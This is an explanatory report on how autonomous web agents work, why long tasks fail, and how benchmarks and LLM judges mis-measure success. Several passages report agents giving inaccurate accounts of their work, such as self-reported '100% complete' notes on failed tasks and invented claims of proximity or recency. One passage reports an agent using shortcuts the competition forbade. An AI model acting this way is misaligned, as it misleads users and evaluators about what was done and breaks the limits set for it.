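# Autonomous web agents: what they get wrong, how they are designed, and whether they recover from errors

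## How a web agent works and why long tasks are hard

A web agent is an AI system that completes tasks on websites. The user describes a task in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, observes the page and picks the next click or keystroke, which other software carries out in a browser. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. Older browser automation follows a script that a programmer wrote for one site, and it tends to break when the site's layout changes. A web agent needs no script, so the same agent can book a hotel and file an expense claim. But the model has to choose every action as it goes, and it gets some of them wrong.

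Such agents are already ordinary consumer products. Since 15 October 2026, ChatGPT's Chrome extension has been able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in the user's open tabs, according to *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026). Google's equivalent, auto browse, reached subscribers to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India in December, according to *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026); a Google vice president had used it on a school lottery form of more than ten pages. Auto browse asks the user to confirm certain sensitive actions, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). Anthropic offers a Chrome extension that clicks, types and takes screenshots.

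### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a double room in Lisbon from 14 to 16 May, under €150 a night, with free cancellation. A smooth run might go like this:

1. The agent observes the home page of a booking site and types "Lisbon" into the destination box.
2. A list of suggestions appears under the box. The agent clicks "Lisbon, Portugal" and passes over Lisbon, Ohio.
3. A calendar opens. The agent clicks the arrival and departure dates and starts the search.
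4. The results page lists several hundred hotels. The agent sets the price limit and ticks "free cancellation".
5. The agent opens one hotel's page, compares the rates, and picks the refundable room at €138 over the non-refundable one at €121.
6. The agent fills in the guest's details, asks the user to confirm, and presses "Book".

Strictly speaking, a step is one round of observing and acting. Each calendar click and each scroll is a separate step, so a real run of this booking could well take twenty or thirty steps.

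The model keeps no memory of the task between rounds. It can use step 2 at step 6 only if the software sends a record of step 2 again, and the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, eventually fills up. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) formally describes the usual compromise, which is to send the latest observation and the model's own earlier responses but drop the earlier pages. The agent in *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) receives a little more: the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, the five latest screenshots and, where relevant, a one-sentence note on what the last action did. Even with this limited history, an average step took in about 10,600 tokens (word fragments and their image equivalents) and produced 127.

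### What the model receives of a page

Screenshots are the most general kind of observation because any application can provide them. For this reason, *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots by default. Screenshots also preserve layout, so the model can tell that a cookie banner is covering the search button. However, the model has to specify a point on the image, which is difficult when the target is small. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, reports that models often missed the day cells of a date picker, each only 24 pixels wide. This makes step 3 of the hotel booking harder than it looks. A screenshot also normally shows only the visible part of the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from images may have to scroll before it can choose a button that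 an agent working from page text already has on its list.

The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. An agent that reads it can refer to a button by name or number, so it doesn't have to work out where on the screen to click. But page code is very verbose. In Vardanyan's example, a single text box, "Total Weight (kg)", takes more than 100 lines of HTML, nearly all of it wrappers and decoration. On a page with several hundred hotels, the useful text would be hard to find among all that code.

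Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page for screen readers, which lists each element's role, label and state. In the tree, the same text box takes up only a few lines. But the tree's quality depends on how well the site labels its elements. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders, including some buttons that open a date picker. The tree can also fail to show which element is on top, so an agent may click on the background while a dialog is open. Some applications, such as Google Sheets, draw their content on a canvas, so the individual elements appear in neither the DOM nor the tree.

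How much the choice matters depends on the model. Ishmam and Marino built three websites, each in six designs from different eras of the web, and tested a small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, on the same tasks with different page inputs. It completed 24.3% of them from HTML, 23.0% from the accessibility tree and 0.6% from plain screenshots. Another small model, Gemma-3 12B, completed 8.8% from screenshots, about half its score with the accessibility tree. These results may not hold for large models. Han's agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 with screenshots and only two limited sources of page text, came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a competition on live websites. Vardanyan prefers to combine the tree with occasional screenshots, which seems sensible because the two fail in different places.

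### Actions and the harness

Web agents choose from a short list of actions. Nearly all can click, type, scroll, wait, go back and declare the task finished. Many can also hover, choose from a dropdown menu, switch tabs or open an address directly. The model only writes down the action it chooses. Software called the harness does everything else, including showing the model the page, carrying out its actions and managing its record of the task.

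Han divides the harness's work at each step into four jobs. It has to read the model's reply correctly, carry out the action on the page, report how the page responded, and put the information the model needs into the next observation. A fault in any of these looks like bad reasoning. In Han's first full run, every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. The service hosting the model was shrinking each screenshot from 1920×1080 pixels to about 1440×810, so the model gave coordinates for the small image and the harness clicked the same coordinates on the full-size page. An agent aiming at the date 16 May would therefore hit something above and to the left of it. In addition, the browser draws native dropdown menus outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshot. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up.

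Han entered the competition four times with the same model, changing only the harness, and the score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100. The size of the gain is uncertain because each score comes from a single run on live sites and each submission bundled several changes. Roughly seven of the first ten points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out. Still, a 26-point gain without a better model is a good reason to attribute any published error rate to the model and harness together.

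The harness also limits what the agent can do. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers on the development tasks came from shortcuts the competition forbade, such as search engines and direct calls to a site's data service. Han removed that action, which was a stronger fix than instructing the model not to use shortcuts would have been.

### What counts as success

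Suppose an agent books the right hotel for the right nights at the right price, but takes the non-refundable rate when the user wanted a refundable one. This run counts as a failure in the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes in full. A partial score gives credit for the parts the agent got right. With one point each for city, dates, price, cancellation terms and a completed booking, the run earns 80%. An agent that made one such mistake on every task would have an average partial score of 80% and a success rate of 0%. Some tests use partial scores to decide which runs pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a run as a pass if it scores at least 0.75.

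The same agent can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three runs, and pass^3 is the share it completes in all three. For one task with success probability p, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in k independent runs as 1 − (1 − p)^k; the chance that all k succeed is p^k. At p = 50% and k = 3, these chances are 87.5% and 12.5%. The gap can be narrower over a whole set of tasks. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half scores 50% on both measures.

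Real agents fall between the two patterns. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran one strong agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. It completed about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70.2% of tasks per run and 61.2% in all three runs. If it had had an independent 70% chance of completing each task on each run, it would have completed about 35% in all three, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks.

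For a hotel booking, the strict measure matters most. A user runs the agent once, and a failed first attempt may leave a wrong booking behind, so success within three attempts is little reassurance. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only a single-attempt success rate, too often from one run.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

Let e be the probability that a step goes wrong, and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step then does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r). A task of n steps succeeds only if no step does lasting damage, and if steps are independent the probability of that is

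(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 2% per step, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Steps in the task | No repair | Agent repairs half its errors | Agent repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 30 | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 67% |

An agent that gets 98 steps in 100 right therefore completes about one 100-step task in eight. Only the product e(1 − r) enters the formula, so repairing half of all errors improves success as much as making half as many, and recovery deserves as much attention as accuracy. This agent's success rate falls to one half on tasks of about 34 steps with no repair, 69 steps if it repairs half its errors, and 346 if it repairs nine in ten.

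The formula is only a rough guide. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The most direct test is *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks and also each subtask separately. The agents called web services directly, with no pages to read. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which counted only the last subtask and the earlier ones it relied on. The rest plausibly arises because errors cluster, meaning that a model that does well at the start of a chain tends to do well on the remainder.

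An agent's success rate is higher when its errors cluster in a few runs than when the same number of errors is spread across many. If 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 200 errors in total, about 13 runs will be error-free if the errors fall at random, but 70 will be if the errors all fall in the other 30. There is some evidence that errors cluster within a single run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses reasoning traces in which the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Those traces were not from web tasks, but a web agent's record also carries its past mistakes into later steps.

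Some errors also do more harm than others. Opening the wrong photo of a hotel wastes one click. Choosing June when the user wanted May spoils every later step, even if the agent carries each one out correctly, and pressing "Book" on the wrong room may be impossible to undo. Early errors seem to do much of the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before it became apparent.

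Finally, the formula ignores the steps that repairs take. Suppose each repair takes five extra steps. At an error rate of 2% with nine in ten errors repaired, a 100-step task grows to about 110 steps, and the chance of success falls from 82% to 80%. The loss is small unless the agent runs out of steps. When Han raised the limit from 40 steps to 80 on eight tasks, the agent solved four of them, up from at most one. But more steps do not help an agent that doesn't change its approach. On ten tasks where the agent had been looping, Han notified the model when its last action had produced no detectable change. The model acknowledged these notes in its written reasoning but kept repeating the action, and it solved none of the ten.

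## Online-Mind2Web: reported success rates checked by people

In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran web agents on a new test, Online-Mind2Web, and had people grade every run. OpenAI's agent, Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, completed 30%. OpenAI had reported a success rate of 87% for Operator on WebVoyager, which in early 2025 was the most widely used test on live websites, and Browser Use's developers had reported 89%. Agent-E, a research agent that separates planning from browsing, completed 28% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, although *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) gives its WebVoyager score as 73.1%.

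### The test and its results

Online-Mind2Web consists of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The tasks include finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax and calculating the FedEx Ground rate for a three-pound package. More than half come unchanged from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection written by crowd workers. Websites change quickly, and 47% of the 650 Mind2Web tasks the researchers sampled no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. The researchers also left out ambiguous tasks and sites protected by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed: up to five for the 83 easy tasks, six to ten for the 143 medium ones, and eleven or more for the 74 hard ones.

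Each agent started on the website named in the task and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people graded each run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%, with SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, narrowly beating the three newer ones. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%, but the average success rate across the six agents fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

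The fall from 89% to 30% may overstate how inflated the WebVoyager scores were, because Xue and colleagues ran Browser Use on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps, which may have caused it to fail some of the harder tasks. A better comparison uses the same agent and step limit on both tests, and *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several such pairs. GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and the small open model Fara-7B scored 73.5% and 34.1%. Both scored more than 30 points lower on Online-Mind2Web, though the two tests use different judges, so the difficulty of the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

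### Why the WebVoyager scores were too high

WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model generated many of its tasks from Mind2Web examples. To find out how easy the tasks were, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that wrote one Google query, opened a result and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks without using any site's own search box, filters or forms. On 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks it solved 22, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

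The judging was also lenient. WebVoyager's automatic judge is a language model that receives the run's screenshots and the agent's final answer, which may contain invented claims. In one Online-Mind2Web task, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It presented its results as near Kentwood, but one car was in Wisconsin and another in California. A judge that accepts such an answer counts a failed run as a success. With GPT-4o as its model, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on only 71.3% of Browser Use's runs, and Browser Use's 89% success rate came from this kind of automatic judging. Xue and colleagues did not have people regrade the original WebVoyager runs, so it is unclear how much of the inflation came from easy tasks and how much from the judge.

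### How WebJudge works

People cannot grade every new agent, so Xue and colleagues also built an LLM judge, called WebJudge. Consider one of their tasks: browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB and sort them by highest price. WebJudge handles a run in three stages:

1. A model lists the task's explicit requirements: used Mercedes-Benz cars, model years 2004 to 2012, highest price first.
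2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model receives the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

The second stage matters for long runs such as Operator's, which often exceeded 100 screenshots. That is too many for a judge that takes all of them as input, and a judge given only the last one can miss a filter the agent set earlier. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer, the main source of false passes.

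WebJudge's instructions are strict about filters. If the user wants prices from $25 to $200 and the agent sets $0 to $200, the run fails. An agent that sets no filter but reads through the list and picks a suitable item could also fail, unless the page already showed every available item. Many users would be happy with that result, so WebJudge partly measures whether an agent used the site as expected.

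The table compares the success rates (%) that people and WebJudge assigned to the same runs, with two different models doing the judging.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 39.8 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 34.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 40.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 35.8 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 59.7 |
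| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 71.8 |

The o4-mini version of the judge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs on average, and the GPT-4o version on 83.6%. Despite this similar agreement, o4-mini was too strict with every agent and GPT-4o was too lenient, and switching between them changes Browser Use's success rate by 14 points. A judge can also give many wrong verdicts and still produce a success rate close to the human one. On Operator's 300 runs, the o4-mini version's success rate was only three points below the human score, but it disagreed with people on 49 runs, so it must have passed about 20 failed runs and failed about 29 successful ones.

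Later checks of judges with this design gave similar results. *StructAgent* (2026) tested one on 150 runs and found 86% agreement, with 7 false passes and 14 false failures. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement for a newer judge, NavEval, which also examines the browser's requests to the website, so it can confirm that a filter took effect. This higher figure covers only SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. It excludes Claude 3.7 and Operator, the two agents on which the o4-mini WebJudge agreed least with people.

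### What the agents got wrong

Xue and colleagues sorted failed runs by hand and looked most closely at Operator. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of its errors, and navigation mistakes for 19.6%. In the Mercedes-Benz task, Operator set the model years to 2001–2012. It used the right control on the right page, and the results looked plausible, but they included cars the user had ruled out.

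Other agents often ignored a requirement. When asked for the most recent health and safety jobs, Browser Use never sorted the listings by date and described the job it had found as the most recent. Three agents looking for the cheapest 27-to-32-inch Samsung or LG monitor with a 4K IPS display typed one loose query into the search box and didn't use the filters. Some runs stopped too early, such as when an agent filled in a form but never clicked "Submit".

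Bad clicks also caused trouble. While filtering men's blazers on Uniqlo's site, Operator picked blue instead of black, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. On FlightAware, it failed to set a time slider to arrivals between 8 and 11 pm. Operator's habit of rechecking its work probably helps explain its lead, but Operator was slow. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes.

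### An audit of WebArena-Lite

WebArena avoids the problem of changing websites by running its own copies of a shop, a shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a map service. Researchers can reset these sites before each evaluation. A program grades each run by fixed rules, for example by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one or checking whether a setting has changed. WebArena-Lite contains 165 of WebArena's tasks.

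In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's runs on all 165 tasks. In the strongest setting, the agent had up to 25 actions, a structured memory that it updated after each action and, for most tasks, a short written guide to the procedure. It failed 102 tasks in this setting. For each failure, reviewers looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing within the remaining actions. They then gave each run one of 16 labels.

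| Failure type | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolled up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Exploration unfinished | Ran out of actions before reaching the necessary page | 13 |
| Premature answer | Answered before finding the evidence or confirming the action | 13 |
| Invalid action format | Wrote an action that the software could not carry out | 9 |
| Incomplete form or edit | Left out an input, save, submit or confirmation | 8 |
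| Exact action repetition | Repeated the same action in the same state | 7 |
| Wrong value or entity | Chose a similar but wrong item, person, date or number | 6 |
| Click without state change | Clicked without effect and did not fix it | 4 |
| Search repetition | Kept rewording a search without getting closer | 3 |
| Unsupported guess | Gave an answer with no basis on the page | 3 |
| Navigation loop | Moved back and forth between pages | 2 |
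| Other execution error | Had a sound plan that failed for another reason | 1 |
| Four remaining types | Strict answer mismatch, missing answer field, wrong page or site, or completion before stopping | 1 |

Four of these types are loops: scrolling, repeated actions, repeated searches and moving between pages. Together they account for 44 of the 102 failures. In another 24 runs, the agent answered too soon, guessed or left a form unfinished. In one of the audited runs, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report.

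Only six failures began with a wrong value or item, in sharp contrast to Operator's filter errors. The websites, agents and labels all differ. Gan and colleagues labelled each failure by the behaviour that started it, rather than by the requirement that the agent didn't meet. The harness probably matters too. Nine failures began with an action that the software could not execute, and a success rate of 38% is low for a model as recent as GPT-5.5.

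In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent recorded in its own notes that the task was 100% complete. Reviewers could measure real progress in 40 of the failures that used up all their actions. On average, these runs got at most 56% of the way, and none met every requirement at any point.

### Successes that the grader missed

Gan and colleagues also found that WebArena's rules reject many correct runs. Across four GPT-5.5 settings, reviewers identified 47 successful runs that the rules had rejected, between 9 and 14 per setting. Counting these runs raised the success rate in the strongest setting from 30.9% to 38.2%. The rules typically rejected correct runs because the answer was in an unexpected format or because the final check missed changes to the site.

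However, the reviewers examined only runs that the grader had failed, so their corrections could only raise the score. Other evidence shows that the grader also passes some failed runs. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs graded by experts. On WebArena tasks, the automatic rules passed 54% of the runs that experts considered successful, and experts rejected 21% of the runs that the rules had passed. Reviewing the passed runs as well might therefore have produced a smaller correction.

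These mistakes affect some agents more than others. According to the experts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. Under the rules, their success rates were 30.8% and 29.5%, which cuts Claude's lead from about 22 points to about one.

An LLM judge can produce the same effect. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, using 300 pairs of runs by these two models from WebArena and three other tests. Claude led by 8.33 points when they asked one judge whether each task had probably succeeded, but by only 1.33 points on the same runs when they asked whether the record supported success. With two other judge models, the lead shrank by between one and three points. A gain of a few points over a rival therefore means little unless the same judge graded both agents, and even then it may depend on the question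 the judge answered.

### When the website is the obstacle

On live sites, an agent may fail because it cannot reach the page it needs. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, OpenWebRL-4B, by trial and error on real websites. In June 2026 they reported a manual review of 100 failed Online-Mind2Web runs from several versions of their model. Pages that did not load, blocked access and CAPTCHAs caused 51 of the failures. Another 27 came from poor reasoning, missing knowledge or lost requirements, 13 from misreading or misclicking the page, and 9 from unclear tasks or mistakes by the judge.

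The 51% figure applies to runs without a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. Yang and colleagues used that service for their main score of 67.0%, so access problems probably account for a smaller share of the failures in those runs. The 51% figure is still striking because the test's creators excluded sites with strong bot protection in 2025. Some sites have presumably tightened their defences since.

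Of the 49 failures with other causes, 27 involved reasoning, knowledge or requirements, which is closer to what Xue and colleagues saw in Operator. For example, Yang and colleagues' agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011 in one run. It set the five-star filter correctly but left the search location on Quincy, a different town in Washington State, and reported a dentist 0.2 miles away.

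### The newest scores

Developers now report far higher success rates. The March 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and from Browser Use (2026), which makes the agent of the same name. Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, provides an outside comparison, but its team has paused updates, and the newest model listed dates from August 2025.

| Test | Agent | Success rate | Reported | Judging |
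|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Browser Use Cloud | 97% | March 2026 | The company's own AI judge |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4, screenshots only | 92.8% | March 2026 | OpenAI names no judge |
| Online-Mind2Web | OpenWebRL-4B | 67.0% | June 2026 | o4-mini with instructions from AgentTrek, another judge |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 in SeeAct | 42.3% | Model of August 2025 | Run reproduced by Princeton |
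| WebArena Verified | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | March 2026 | The test's own grader |
| WebArena-Lite | GPT-5.5 with memory and guides | 30.9%; 38.2% corrected | October 2026 | Fixed rules, then human review of failures |

The top two scores are not comparable. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that collects published results, says so and describes OpenAI's judge as a different one that works from screenshots. The page also lists ABP with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5% and TinyFish at 90.0%, while Browser Use puts them at 86% and 81%. Different judges are the most likely reason. OpenWebRL's 67.0% has a similar problem, because judgments made with AgentTrek's instructions matched people's on only 66.9% of runs when Xue and colleagues tried them with GPT-4o.

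The harness that runs a model also affects its score. On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 42.3% in the SeeAct harness and 32.0% in Browser Use's, a difference of ten points from the harness alone. The gap between GPT-5's 42.3% and GPT-5.4's 92.8% therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI's models improved. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the test, tries to limit such differences. It keeps human and automatic scores in separate tables and asks developers to start on the specified site, withhold the agent's own answers from the judge, and use o4-mini as the judge.

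The WebArena scores can't all be compared with each other either, because they come from different versions of the benchmark. WebArena Verified has repaired tasks and graders, while WebArena-Lite has only 165 tasks, so GPT-5.4's 67.3% on the first and GPT-5.5's 38.2% on the second do not show that GPT-5.5 is worse. In June 2026, the aggregator Wizwand's *SOTA Web navigation benchmarks and papers with code* listed 71.6% for an agent called OpAgent on the original WebArena, which is not comparable with either score. OpenAI's own results on WebArena Verified allow a fairer comparison and show a modest gain, from 65.4% for GPT-5.2 to 67.3% for GPT-5.4. For its newest generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark finish 1.9 times as fast, but gives no success rate for Online-Mind2Web or WebArena.

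Lenient judging is unlikely to explain all of the rise in success rates on Online-Mind2Web since 2025. WebJudge's lowest agreement with people for any agent was 79%. If OpenAI's judge agreed with people equally rarely and all its mistakes favoured GPT-5.4, people would still have passed about 72% of GPT-5.4's runs, compared with 61% of Operator's.

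## Odysseys: what agents get wrong on long tasks across several sites

Each Online-Mind2Web task takes place on one website, but real errands often involve several. Someone planning a trip may move between an airline, a map, a hotel site and a document, carrying dates and prices from one to the next. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 long tasks of this kind on live websites. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 44.5% of them.

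### Building the tasks

Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 248 people in the US and UK and gave them a program that read their Chrome history. The participants wrote 2,380 descriptions of what they had been trying to do in each stretch of browsing. A language model classified 72% of the descriptions as inaccurate, for example when someone wrote about finding a good laptop but the history showed a single product page. The model then rewrote the descriptions and the researchers checked them by hand, which left 696 that were usable.

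Most of these histories covered a short visit to one site, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into 90 longer tasks. It also expanded single histories into 80 hard tasks meant to take hours, and the researchers wrote the remaining 30. The tasks therefore reflect real interests, but a language model put together most of the workflows. The instructions average 272 words, probably more than most users would type, and specify sites, price limits and which tabs to leave open.

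In one easy task, the user is setting up a kitchen. The agent has to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, check whether Le Creuset sells its 5.5-quart Dutch oven in light green, and play a YouTube video about dishwasher installation. Easy tasks have at most five planned stages. There are 45 easy, 46 medium and 109 hard tasks, so the hard ones weigh heavily in the overall score. None of the tasks requires logging in or buying anything.

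### One verdict per criterion

Each task has between 3 and 12 success criteria, 6.1 on average. In the kitchen task, one criterion is that the agent confirms on the Le Creuset page whether the 5.5-quart size comes in light green. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, passes or fails each criterion separately, using every action and screenshot from the run. The partial score is the share of criteria passed, and a task counts as complete only if all of them pass.

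To check the judge, people marked the criteria for 120 of Opus 4.6's runs. Jang and colleagues then compared these marks with their own judge and with WebJudge, which gives one verdict for the whole run. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 50% for both judges. The criterion judge agreed with people on 92.6% of runs, for a kappa of 0.849. WebJudge agreed on 75.2%, for a kappa of 0.508, which is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. WebJudge erred mostly by being too strict. It passed 70% of the runs that people considered complete, while the criterion judge passed 97%.

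It makes sense that narrow questions are easier to judge. A single verdict has to cover half a dozen requirements and often more than 80 screenshots, and doubt about any one requirement can lead the judge to fail the whole run. However, the comparison probably favors the criterion judge, because people appear to have used the same list of criteria to reach their verdicts, and WebJudge never received that list.

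The choice of judge also changes the measured gap between models. Opus 4.6 led the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B by 31 points when scored against the criteria and by 19 when scored by WebJudge.

Even when graders agree, a score can be misleading if the criteria are too loose. In one task, the user wanted the next three classes at a yoga studio in Fresno. The studio's website blocked access, so Opus took the timetable from an archived copy dated June 2024. The run scored 100%, although a timetable nearly two years old is not a reliable source for upcoming classes.

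### Results within 100 steps

The table shows the success rate (%) by difficulty, with the partial score (%) and the average number of steps over all tasks.

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Partial score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 68.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 55.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 49.8 | 80.4 |
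| Qwen-3.5-9B | 13.5 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 42.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5 | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 76.6 |

Opus 4.6 completed all but one of the easy tasks but only 12 of the 109 hard ones. It still satisfied 53.2% of the criteria on hard tasks, so in most of its failures there it did much of the work but didn't finish. A 100-step run took about half an hour and cost about $2.50.

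### Researching too long and stopping too soon

In 6 of the 12 runs where it scored zero, Opus 4.6 gathered information until it reached the 100-step limit and left the requested document empty. It reached that limit on 39% of all tasks.

GPT-5.4 did the opposite in 4 of its 7 zero-score runs. It wrote a long plan that correctly identified the pages to visit, then ended the run after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser. Opus failed 111 tasks in total and GPT-5.4 failed 133, so these few runs illustrate the two behaviors but don't show how common they are.

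Both models often found ways around problems on individual pages. When a shoe shop's product page came up blank, GPT-5.4 found the size and stock status in the page's source code. Both models were much worse at deciding when they had enough information to start writing.

Jang and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 200 steps. Its success rate rose from 44.5% at 100 steps to 59.5% at 150 and 76.5% at 200, so the original limit had cut short many of the runs that failed. More steps did not help Qwen-3.5-9B, which had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and still only one by step 200. Opus reached 64.5% on the same tasks. Qwen kept switching between tabs without finishing any part of the work.

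Opus still did too much research under the larger limit of 200 steps. On a task to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates across every weekend in May. It filtered the Yankees' home games but never opened the pages that gave prices, and it used all 200 steps without writing the plan. On another task, it opened seven or eight pages on ClinicalTrials.gov, then switched to a Python script to fetch the trials. It never filled in the document and failed all seven criteria. Even if every run that hit the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, Opus would still have failed 14% of the tasks.

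### Thirty baseball stadiums

Tasks with 10 to 30 parallel parts stopped both leading models. In one of them, the user wants to see one game at each of the 30 Major League Baseball stadiums in a single summer. The agent has to:

1. Choose a real date at each stadium from the schedule on MLB.com, preferring games with stars such as Shohei Ohtani.
2. Put the stops in order with Google Flights and compare flying with driving for each leg.
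3. Find a reasonably priced hotel for each game on Booking.com, within about two miles of the stadium if possible.
4. Find a well-known local place to eat near each stadium on Yelp.
5. Write everything into a document in CryptPad, an online editor, with running totals of the cost.

This comes to 30 games, 29 journeys with two prices each, 30 hotels and 30 restaurants, or 148 pieces of information. With 100 steps, the agent has less than one step for each. If a hotel search takes only two steps, the 30 hotels use 60 of the 100. An agent working through the pages by hand probably could not have finished the task within the limit.

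The stages also depend on each other. If an agent chooses dates based on their star players, the itinerary may include Miami one evening and Seattle the next. The agent therefore needs a rough route before it settles the dates, although the instructions put the dates first.

On broad tasks of this kind, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often got stuck in the first stage, such as collecting schedules, and never reached flights, hotels or the document. Both scored zero on every such task. The criteria make zero more likely, because one requires a date and matchup for all 30 stadiums and another requires the cheaper way to travel between all the stops. An agent that found 25 dates would get no credit for them. Still, a user would prefer 25 finished rows to an empty document, and an agent could produce them by recording each stadium as it went. Jang and colleagues suggest making agents plan explicitly around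 their remaining steps, or handing parts of the task to subagents.

Smaller agents also often deliver answers that are incomplete or wrong. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested them on questions whose answers have several parts, such as the names of committee members spread over different pages of a conference site. Training an 8-billion-parameter model by trial and error raised the share of questions it answered at all from 50.7% to 96.0%, but the share it answered fully correctly rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. The trained model often stopped once it had a plausible partial list. In other runs it found the right facts but left them out of its answer or put them in the wrong field. A longer context window raised the share of answered questions to 99.3% but slightly lowered the quality of the answers.

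### Why the October scores are so much higher

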